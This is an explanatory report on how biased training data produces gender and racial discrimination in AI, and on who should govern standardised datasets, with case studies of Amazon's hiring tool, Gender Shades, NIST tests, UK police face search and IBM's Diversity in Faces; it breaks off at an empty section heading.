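# Standardised datasets as a response to gender and racial bias in AI, and who should govern them

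## How biased data leads to discriminatory AI, and what standardising datasets can mean

Most artificial intelligence in use today relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of from rules written by hand. In the simplest case, each example has a label, which is the answer the system should learn to give. A medical scan might be labelled with a diagnosis, and a past loan with whether the borrower repaid it. Training adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on examples outside the training data. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test examples that many developers use to compare their models.

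A model can do well on a benchmark overall and still serve one group of people badly. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a credit model that maximises a lender's overall profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants. It does so because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods on racial grounds. Many people have proposed standardising datasets to reduce disparities, which are measured differences between groups in error rates or outcomes. They mean different things by standardising, and the faults it can correct depend on which meaning is used.

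Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment shows several of the faults together. In 2014 a team at the company began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), citing people familiar with the project who spoke to Reuters, reports that the team trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

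Engineers made the programs neutral to those particular terms, but the models might still have sorted people in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said that the tool also often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random.

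### Four routes from data to discrimination

The obvious explanation for the Amazon case is underrepresentation, which means that a group has too few examples for the model to learn to serve it well. Training reduces total errors, and a group that makes up a tenth of the examples contributes little to that total. Where the group's pattern differs from the majority's, the model tends to fit the majority.

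More women's résumés might not have fixed the tool, though. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that a program that looks for résumés like the ones in its training data is almost bound to reproduce the existing workforce. The fault lies in the standard used to define a good candidate. This is close to label bias, where the recorded answers are systematically wrong or unfair for one group. A common example is arrest records, which overstate crime among Black Americans relative to others because police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods. Medical records understate illness among people who had worse access to care, and an American hospital algorithm had a similar fault because it used past spending as a measure of medical need.

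Amazon's engineers could not simply remove the problem by editing because of proxies, which are recorded features that stand in for something else. A postcode can stand in for race, for example, or a women's college for gender. Sometimes only a combination of features acts as a proxy, such as a person's browsing history. Deleting gender or race from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, therefore leaves much of that information in place.

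Learned stereotypes are a somewhat different problem, because there may be no label to correct. A language model learns by predicting how text continues across an enormous body of writing, and it is supposed to pick up the associations between words. *How AI Fails Women* (2026), from the Gender Equity Policy Institute, reports that such models mostly produce a man when asked for an "intelligent" person and a woman when asked for a "beautiful" one. It also describes a medical test of GPT-4, a 2023 model, in which the patient's shortness of breath came from a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety disorder higher among the likely diagnoses when the patient was a woman. Biased output like this can then end up in the data developers use to train the next model.

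Bias also appears in hiring. The writer Caroline Criado Perez cites a 2025 audit, *Who Gets the Callback?*, which tested openly available language models on about 332,000 real job postings and found that the models were less likely to recommend women.

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much three of the four routes matter. They took seven datasets that fairness researchers often use, including American census incomes, German bank loans, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They damaged the training portion of each in a controlled way and left the test portion unchanged. Then they measured the gap in true positive rate between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. The true positive rate is the share of people who merit the favourable outcome, or who have the illness, whom the model correctly identifies. The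 models never received the protected attribute (gender, ethnicity and so on) as an input.

Removing some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data usually did little to widen the gap, which grew by a statistically significant amount in two of eight comparisons. With no women in the training set, the gap for women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 in the census income data and from 0.01 to 0.06 in the X-ray data. Corrupting the labels had a much larger effect. When the researchers changed one in five of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, the income gap rose to 0.21, the same as with no women in the training set, and the X-ray gap rose to 0.09. When they changed all of these labels, the gaps reached 0.55 and 0.48.

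The harm from biased labels depended on whether other data in the record could act as a proxy for the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by training a second model to predict the attribute from the rest of the record, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gender was almost perfectly predictable from chest X-rays (0.998) and nearly so from census income data (0.93), and label bias did heavy damage in both datasets. In the datasets on reoffending and employment, the score was below 0.7, and even the most extreme label corruption did not significantly change the gap between groups. The model still got worse, however, because without a good proxy it could not confine the effect of the wrong labels to the group they concerned, and its true positive rate fell for the advantaged group as well.

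The paper suggests that when labels are even mildly biased, a disadvantaged group may do better if developers leave it out of the training data. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

The results also have a wider limit, because the "unbiased" test data were random samples of the original datasets and so kept any prejudice in the original labels. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing first and training second.

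### A worked example

An invented example shows why adding people and correcting labels have such different effects. An employer gives applicants a test, and in both group A and group B the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Applicants in group A are qualified for the job if they score above 50, while those in group B are qualified if they score above 40, because the test understates their ability by ten points. The model receives only the score, so it can learn only one cut-off for both groups.

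Suppose the training data contain 900 people from A and 100 from B. Each point on the scale then has nine A's and one B. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 49 would accept one more qualified B but also nine unqualified A's, so the cut-off with the fewest errors is 50. That cut-off produces no errors for A but rejects 10 of the 60 qualified B's. The model is 99% accurate across the 1,000 people, and all its errors are in group B.

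If the data is balanced, with 500 from each group, each point on the scale has five A's and five B's. Lowering the cut-off by one point between 50 and 40 then accepts five more qualified B's and five more unqualified A's, so every cut-off in that range makes exactly 50 errors. At 50, the model rejects 50 of the 300 qualified B's, or one in six, as before. At 40, it rejects no qualified B's but accepts 50 unqualified A's. Nothing in the data favours either end of the range. Balancing has changed who may bear the errors but has not removed any. An employer who chose 45 and applied it to the original 900 A's and 100 B's would accept 45 unqualified A's and reject 5 qualified B's.

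A model that also receives each person's group avoids this trade-off. It can use a cut-off of 50 for A and 40 for B and make no errors, however many people are in each group. But two people with the same score can then get different answers because they belong to different groups. Ferrara defines equal treatment as a model whose internal logic does not depend on group membership, directly or through proxies, and by that definition the only error-free model in the example is unfair. People who care about discrimination disagree about whether it is unfair, and better data will not settle the disagreement.

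The labels so far have been correct. In the example of the 900 and the 100, suppose instead that prejudiced assessors had recorded people in B as qualified only if they scored above 60. A model that is given each person's group will learn a cut-off of 50 for A and 60 for B. It will match every recorded label but reject 20 of the 60 qualified people in B, twice as many as the single cut-off did. If the same assessors also labelled the test data, the test will show no errors.

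The information that removed every error under correct labels now does the most harm. Strong proxies produced the same pattern in the real datasets. A model with the score alone would have kept the cut-off at 50 and rejected 10. If anything, balancing the groups makes matters worse here. With 500 people from each group and the prejudiced labels, every cut-off from 50 to 60 fits the records equally well, and at 60 the model rejects 100 of the 300 qualified B's and 50 qualified A's.

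| Training data | What the model receives | Best cut-off on the recorded labels | Qualified B's it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 A, 100 B, correct labels | Score | 50 | 10 of 60 |
| 500 A, 500 B, correct labels | Score | Anything from 40 to 50 | 0 to 50 of 300 |
| Either mix, correct labels | Score and group | 50 for A, 40 for B | None |
| 900 A, 100 B, prejudiced labels | Score | 50 | 10 of 60 |
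| 900 A, 100 B, prejudiced labels | Score and group | 50 for A, 60 for B | 20 of 60 |
| 500 A, 500 B, prejudiced labels | Score | Anything from 50 to 60 | 50 to 100 of 300 |

The example is simpler than real hiring because it specifies who is qualified. A real employer learns this only about the people it hired, since it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

### One dataset, one set of rules, or one form to fill in

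"Standardised dataset" can mean one collection that many developers use. In the example, a public body might assemble applicants from both groups and label them by how well they did in the job, for instance by hiring a sample of them regardless of score. A model that receives the group as an input would learn the right cut-offs from this data. The dataset might be more useful as a benchmark, because it would reveal the 20 wrongly rejected people who can't be identified from the assessors' own records.

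A shared dataset also spreads its flaws. If it repeats the assessors' labels, every employer that trains a model on it will reject the same 20 people. They would have a better chance of being hired if each firm made its own mistakes.

Standardising can also mean setting common requirements, so that developers keep their own datasets but each dataset has to meet the same criteria. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach. What such rules could fix in the example depends on what they require. If a tenth of all applicants come from group B, the set of 900 and 100 would pass a test of representativeness despite its faults. A rule requiring equal numbers would shift the burden of error as already described. A rule against using group membership as an input would rule out the error-free model and leave any proxies in place. Only a requirement to check the labels against an independent measure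 would address the assessors' prejudice, and employers would find that requirement the hardest to meet.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (2022) identifies a further difficulty with general criteria. Discrimination depends on context, so nobody can judge a dataset without knowing its purpose. Records of women alone are suitable for a tool that deals with cervical cancer but not for one that allocates hospital beds. The study also argues that accuracy can be the wrong aim. A database of executive appointments that accurately reflects how few women held such posts would need deliberate correction before anyone could use it to hire fairly.

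The least demanding proposal is common documentation, a structured record of how a dataset came about, whom it covers and what people should use it for. Much of this work is modelled on *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues for a questionnaire that a dataset's creators fill in. Before then, there was generally no settled method for documenting datasets, according to *Data quality requirements for inclusive, non-biased and trustworthy AI* (Balahur, Jenet et al., 2022). The Data Nutrition Label followed. Such formats disclose how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data, who is responsible for them, and where the gaps are. Software can fill in part of the record by counting duplicates, outliers and skewed distributions.

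Croissant, a later format, describes machine-learning datasets in a common vocabulary that both computers and people can read. It was developed in the open under MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. *Croissant* (2024), the paper that introduced the format, reports that the large dataset repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML have integrated it. Google Research's *Croissant*, which announced version 1.0, describes an extension for responsible AI that covers matters such as labelling and the life cycle of the data. In version 1.1, MLCommons (2026) added a traceable history of where data came from and usage policies that software can enforce.

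The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone. This wide uptake is weak evidence about fairness, because a Croissant file can leave out the responsible-AI fields. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS already required a Croissant file with each dataset submitted to its evaluations and datasets track, but it had to add a separate rule to make those fields compulsory (NeurIPS, 2026).

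In the worked example, documentation alone would not change the labels or the cut-off. But a prospective user could learn from a good datasheet that the set has nine A's for every B and that the labels are assessors' opinions. A careful user might then look for a better measure of who can do the job. The benefit depends on somebody reading the datasheet and having an alternative.

Ceccon and colleagues want documentation to include numbers, and they propose a "Data Bias Profile" with one measure for each of their three biases. The simplest, for representation, is the difference between the two groups' shares of the data, which is 0.8 for the set of 900 and 100 and zero for the balanced one. For label bias, they check whether a trained model separates positive from negative cases less well in the disadvantaged group. This catches labels that someone has flipped at random within a group. It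 could miss a perfectly consistent prejudice, since the model that learned 50 for A and 60 for B separates the recorded labels without error in both groups. They concede that it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from corruption.

### Where the proposals came from

The early policy documents often do not distinguish between the three ideas. The usual source for the phrase "gold standard datasets" is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2021 by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its wording is more cautious than the phrase suggests. Under paragraph 76, member states *should* promote good-quality, robust datasets and be vigilant about how they are collected and used. This *could*, "if possible and feasible", include investing in gold standard datasets that are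 diverse and have a valid legal basis, including the consent of the people concerned where the law requires it. The paragraph also encourages standards for annotating datasets, with data broken down by gender and other characteristics, so that users can easily determine how a dataset was gathered and what it contains.

Paragraph 76 therefore covers both a common collection and common documentation, but only the collection has an escape clause. Other parts of the Recommendation read more like common requirements. For example, member states should promote training datasets whose diversity reflects their populations, and should ensure that the quality of training data is continually evaluated. Paragraph 76 does not specify who would maintain a gold standard dataset or correct it later, though it implies that governments would pay.

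Campaigners for women's rights asked for more. The A+ Alliance's *Declaration* (2021) called for the active production of open datasets broken down by gender, and argued that correcting skewed data on a mass scale would require international cooperation. Caitlin Kraft-Buchman co-founded the alliance and also founded Women at the Table, a gender-equality organisation based in Switzerland (Byford and Kraft-Buchman, *Diversity in the AI life-cycle with Caitlin Kraft-Buchman*, 2024). In 2024, Kraft-Buchman made a stronger version of the call in recommendations in *AI for Good*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU: "Construct large new unbiased datasets", with attention to quality as well as quantity, for the public good.

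"Unbiased" is the difficult term there, because a gender-balanced dataset would still fail women if it used the assessors' labels. Kraft-Buchman partly addresses this by calling for investment in oversight of data collection and for people to verify the data. She also lists the datasets alongside mandatory impact assessments, testing throughout a system's life and a right to contest decisions. Women at the Table does not appear to think that data alone would be enough. The Gender Equity Policy Institute takes a similar view, arguing that some systems need more representative data, while others need a change in what they predict or limits on where people may use them.

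The European Parliament's study of July 2022 described how common requirements could be administered through a certificate for databases. The certificate could attest that a dataset's developer had applied the best available practices against significant bias, or that the developer had supplied accurate information about the data so that others would not misuse them. The European Parliamentary Research Service set out three possible certifiers: public authorities, authorised third parties, or the developers themselves. Because of the cost, it doubted that certificates should be compulsory, but it thought it imprudent to build a high-risk system on uncertified data. It expected the market to make certification normal instead.

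The study acknowledges that its proposal would not eliminate bias, because techniques for removing bias from data before training have limited effect and a system built on certified data can still produce biased results in use. It also raises concerns about the burden on small firms, and cites an estimate of roughly €9,000 a year for an external audit of an AI system. To ease that burden, it favours having public institutions make high-quality databases available to private companies, which would make the common collection a form of subsidy.

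A certificate needs an agreed standard, and in June 2022 there was none. That month, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the two European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC held a workshop on data quality for AI, with more than 178 participants from 36 countries. Balahur and colleagues report that speakers in the session on bias agreed there was no good definition of data quality for AI. The panel on documentation identified two tasks that seemed achievable with fairly little effort: a standard checklist for assessing datasets and a method for tracing where data came from. It gave equal priority to a unified scheme for labelling data, but expected this to take much longer because the field had no consensus on it.

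Labels deserved priority. One study that Balahur and colleagues cite found that correcting a tenth of the mislabelled samples by hand improved performance about as much as doubling the size of the dataset. But hand correction is slow and tedious. Preparing, labelling and cleaning data already took about 60% of data scientists' time, and the panel saw few incentives for private companies to document or share the results.

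The mix of registrations for the workshop is relevant to who should govern such standards. The private sector made up 36% of registrations, and civil society, which included charities, trade unions and some individuals, made up 4%. Participants disagreed on where to start. Several industry panels wanted common terminology first, while in the discussion of France's national testing laboratory, which checks whether products comply with the rules, the preference was to start with methods of measurement. Such a laboratory needs specialised datasets to test a system for bias, and the workshop's report describes building them as important but not easy.

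## Gender Shades and the face recognition tests that followed

Four years before the workshop, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research had already built a small dataset for testing bias. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark holds portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. In *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), they used it to test commercial programs that guess from a photograph of a face whether the person is a man or a woman. One of the programs was made by Microsoft, where Gebru worked. Gebru also led the datasheets proposal.

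Buolamwini and Gebru needed a new benchmark because the existing ones contained so few dark-skinned women. By one estimate, Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that the field treated as its gold standard, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Buolamwini and Gebru rated the skin of the people in two other benchmarks and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a set for testing age and gender classifiers. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so a program could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

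Parliamentarians were a practical choice because their identities are public and parliaments post official portraits online with few restrictions on reuse. Buolamwini and Gebru looked for parliaments with a high share of women, then picked countries towards the two ends of the range of skin colour, with Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa at one end and Iceland, Finland and Sweden at the other. The resulting dataset was 44.6% female and 46.4% darker-skinned.

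Gender Shades classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. Three annotators, including the two researchers, rated each portrait, and a surgical dermatologist gave the definitive label. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The researchers preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary between countries. However, the scale is itself skewed, as it distinguishes more finely among light skins than among dark ones. The gender labels were based on names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and appearance, and had only two categories.

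The three programs were Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. Their overall error rates were 6.3%, 12.1% and 10.0% respectively. Each was wrong less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's was wrong about one time in five, and the other two about one time in three. Better photographs from the European parliaments might have explained some of this, so the researchers repeated the test on the South African members alone and found that error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women.

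### The 2019 re-test

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reused the same benchmark to find out whether naming the companies had changed anything. In August 2018 they tested new versions of the three products and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of each group whose gender each program got wrong.

| Product | Tested | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
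|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2017 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Microsoft | 2018 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 2017 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Face++ | 2018 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 2017 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| IBM | 2018 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | 2018 | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Kairos | 2018 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

Raji and Buolamwini report that all three named companies released updates within seven months of the first audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM's program still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women. Amazon's and Kairos's programs performed much as the other three had in 2017.

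The comparison suggests that public audits lead the companies they name to improve but have little effect on the rest of the market. Amazon could have read the first paper and run the same test on itself. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The re-test measured only outputs, so it can't show whether better-balanced training data produced the gains, though researchers have since run experiments on that question. The figures describe products from 2017 and 2018 and are not a sound basis for judging what these companies sell today.

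### From guessing gender to recognising a person

*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, which assign a gender label to the face in a single photograph. People often cite it as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. A recognition system compares two photographs and scores how alike the faces are. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold, which the operator can usually set.

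A face recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold for a match produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

How much either error matters depends on how the system is used. Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison, and Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in NIST's account of its tests that a false negative may just mean trying again. A police search is one-to-many, and a false positive puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. The Federation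 of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026.

NIST had been testing face recognition systems for years, and in 2019 it published its first large study of how their errors differ between demographic groups. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots and pictures from visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings.

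False positives varied between groups much more than false negatives. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. False positives were also more common for women than for men, and for the very old and the very young than for adults in between. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not show the gap between Asian and white faces. Grother and colleagues did not test for causes, but they thought the mix of faces in the training data might explain why. In one-to-many searches, African American women had the highest false positive rates, though a few of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups.

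NIST still runs the tests, and developers can submit new algorithms at any time of year. In 2022 it published another report on how to summarise differences between groups in a single figure. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, its current results page, includes a table of error rates by age, sex and race for one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025. Gaps between groups remain. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a vendor of face comparison software, quotes a figure from the Federation of American Scientists for the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false positive rate among West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

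That ratio compares the groups with the highest and lowest error rates in a long list, and it doesn't measure how often either error happens. If the rate for the men were one in a million, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800. That is tolerable for unlocking a phone but a bigger problem in a police search, which makes a comparison for every photograph in the database and so has many more chances of error.

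### The search tool on the UK police database

British police can search about 19 million photographs taken in custody for a face that resembles someone in CCTV or phone footage. They run around 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office added face search in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, with an algorithm from the company Cognitec. It commissioned an independent test in the winter of 2023 and published the results in December 2025.

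The UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, ran the test and describes its method in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 people whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022 for a test of a different product. They were agency actors and extras, plus teenage police cadets, and all had consented. Some photographs imitated custody pictures, and others were selfies or other phone and camera shots.

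The laboratory mixed reference photographs of these people into about 180,000 real custody pictures, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white). It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not.

With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns someone, even when the person is not in the database. The next table shows how often searches for people not in the database returned at least one wrong candidate, at three thresholds. The last column shows how often searches for people in the database found them at a stricter threshold of 0.90, at which no group had any false positives.

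| Group | Wrong candidate, threshold 0.85 | Wrong candidate, threshold 0.80 | Wrong candidate, threshold 0.70 | Right person found, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |

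At 0.80 the rate for Black women is almost 100 times the rate for white women. The test included only 60 Black women and 82 white women, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, which would seem better if judged alone, but 0.70 is the worse setting because seven in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the collection return somebody else.

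A false positive harms the person whose custody photograph is wrongly returned, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the CCTV picture. Who is harmed therefore also depends on whom the police search for, and the National Physical Laboratory found that this can matter more than bias in the algorithm. It recalculated the results as if searches followed the pattern of arrests, where about 69% of those arrested are white men. At a threshold of 0.70, white men made up 29% of the wrong top candidates, Asian men (7% of arrests) made up 27%, and Black women (1% of arrests) made up 9%. These shares assume a collection with equal numbers from each group, which the real database is unlikely to have.

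The threshold the police use is not public. According to the Home Office's summary, the chance of finding a person who is in the database is over 99% "at the operational setting". In the laboratory's results, that figure is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the setting was presumably 0.80 or lower. The same summary describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

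*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, draws on documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the change the following month, after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%, according to Briefly's summary of the investigation.

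The complaint may have been partly justified. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes more than nine in ten false positives and loses fewer than two in a hundred correct matches. The fall from 56% to 14% is far larger than that loss of correct matches would explain. Probably some of the lost matches had been wrong, and others were correct but fell below the stricter threshold because real CCTV stills score much lower than clean portraits. The published figures aren't enough to work out how many there were of each.

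The Home Office responded in December 2025 that people, not the algorithm, make the decisions. It said a trained operator and then an investigator check each possible match and look for other evidence. The laboratory did not test whether these checks correct the bias. Police reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate.

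The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. CaraComp reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Such a high share suggests that the stricter threshold has not been restored.

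A replacement algorithm from the company Idemia is due to reach police forces in 2027. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls it "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The document also promises a legal requirement for independent bias testing and a watchdog that could go to court to stop a force from using a technology. Both are still plans. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office's response to a public consultation, says the government intends to introduce the legislation.

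The claim about bias is based on the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same 401 people. Idemia scores likeness on a different scale, and its algorithm made no errors at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. Gaps between groups reappear outside that range. For example, at a threshold of 7,727 the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

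The result is very good, but narrower than the Home Office makes it sound. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so each search has many more chances to turn up a lookalike with a high score. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, and that police may have to adjust the threshold to suit. The range of thresholds that gave no errors on clear portraits could disappear with blurred ones.

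### Open photographs and withheld ones

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark and NIST's tests both use shared datasets, but with opposite rules about access. The benchmark's portraits came from public websites, so anyone can check a label or dispute a skin rating, and a journalist or a small research group can test a product without asking permission. A company can also collect the same 1,270 portraits and adjust its program until it classifies them correctly, which would prove little about its accuracy on other faces. There is no evidence that the three companies did this, but the re-test could not have detected it.

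An academic benchmark can also become too easy to be useful. Microsoft's 1.5% error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 meant about four errors in 271 faces, too few to measure further progress. Somebody then has to pay for a harder replacement, and two researchers with a published paper have no particular duty to do so. Later open collections of diverse faces came from companies, IBM in 2019 and Sony in 2025.

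NIST runs a continuing, publicly funded test programme. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs they never see, so they can't train on the test. They can still learn from it indirectly by submitting repeated versions and keeping the ones that score well.

When a test dataset is secret, outsiders have to trust its labels. In the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues took race from government files and used country of birth where the files didn't record race. Most of the people in the photographs could not have refused, because mugshots and visa pictures are compulsory. The 401 people in the British test, by contrast, agreed to take part.

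A withheld test may also have no effect on what people buy or keep using. NIST publishes its results but can't make anyone act on them, and Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk, even as accuracy improves, in slides with data up to 2026. British police, for example, were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that upgrades since then had significantly reduced the bias. If that is right, some of the bias came from using an old version.

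Buolamwini and Gebru had no customer to protect and could publish as soon as they were ready. In Britain, the Home Office bought the software, commissioned the test and decided when to publish the results. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. It was published eight months later. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, complained that police had deployed the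 tool without adequate safeguards.

The British dataset is also becoming less useful, because one algorithm has a perfect score on it and the photographs can't show whether the next one is better. The police collected it to test a product from NEC, and the laboratory has since used it to test software from Cognitec and Idemia. In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported using it again, on Corsight's Apollo 4, which scans live video. Harder photographs might show differences between the best algorithms. Every photograph of the 401 volunteers had to be in focus, but the inspectors found that officers had been uploading blurred images and images with several faces, which suggests what a harder test should include.

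## Two diverse face datasets: IBM in 2019 and Sony in 2025

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset that describes about a million photographs of faces. IBM said that *Gender Shades* had prompted the work, as Rivero notes in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program* (2020). The company hoped the dataset would help researchers study why face recognition works better for some people than for others.

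Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, blamed the problem on how developers train these systems rather than on the technology itself. In six of the eight well-known face datasets they compared, more than 80% of the faces were lighter-skinned. They thought age, gender and skin colour were too crude to capture how faces differ, so they set out to measure faces in much more detail.

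The photographs came from YFCC-100M, a public collection of about 100 million images uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr. IBM kept only those with a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a picture. It then dropped black-and-white and blurred photographs, very small faces, and faces turned away from the camera, leaving about 970,000 faces.

This procedure did not favour groups with too few photographs, and the dataset's diversity was mostly in its measurements. Merler and colleagues expected the faces to follow the mix in the Flickr collection. They conceded that Flickr's users were a skewed sample of humanity and that the dataset was "not completely balanced".

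There were 47 of these for each face, in ten groups. Many were distances and proportions, such as the width of the nose relative to its height. For skin colour, IBM used a formula called the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

Here L is the lightness of the skin in the image and b is its yellowness, and a higher angle means lighter skin. Software can calculate the angle for a million photographs, whereas the Fitzpatrick ratings in *Gender Shades* needed a dermatologist. But the angle describes the skin as it appears in the photograph, so someone standing in poor light has a lower L and gets a darker score.

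A model estimated each person's age and gender from the photograph, and three crowd workers then gave their own estimates. Merler and colleagues acknowledged that the age model was "not likely to be fair", because its training data had been narrow, and the gender model had the same origin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gender model's scores averaged 0.27, while the crowd workers' labels split almost evenly between men and women. The model was apparently skewed heavily towards one gender, the kind of bias the dataset was supposed to help researchers remove.

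IBM summarised the variety of its faces with a measure that ecologists use for species. If a share pᵢ of the faces falls into category i, and there are S categories, then:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and evenness = H / ln S

A perfectly even split scores 1, and an 80/20 split between two categories scores 0.72. IBM's faces scored above 0.99 on every distance and proportion, 0.91 on skin colour and 0.82 on predicted age. The scores are hard to interpret because they depend on where the researchers drew the lines between categories. An even spread of nose widths is also little guide to whether a program will recognise dark-skinned women.

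### The people in the photographs

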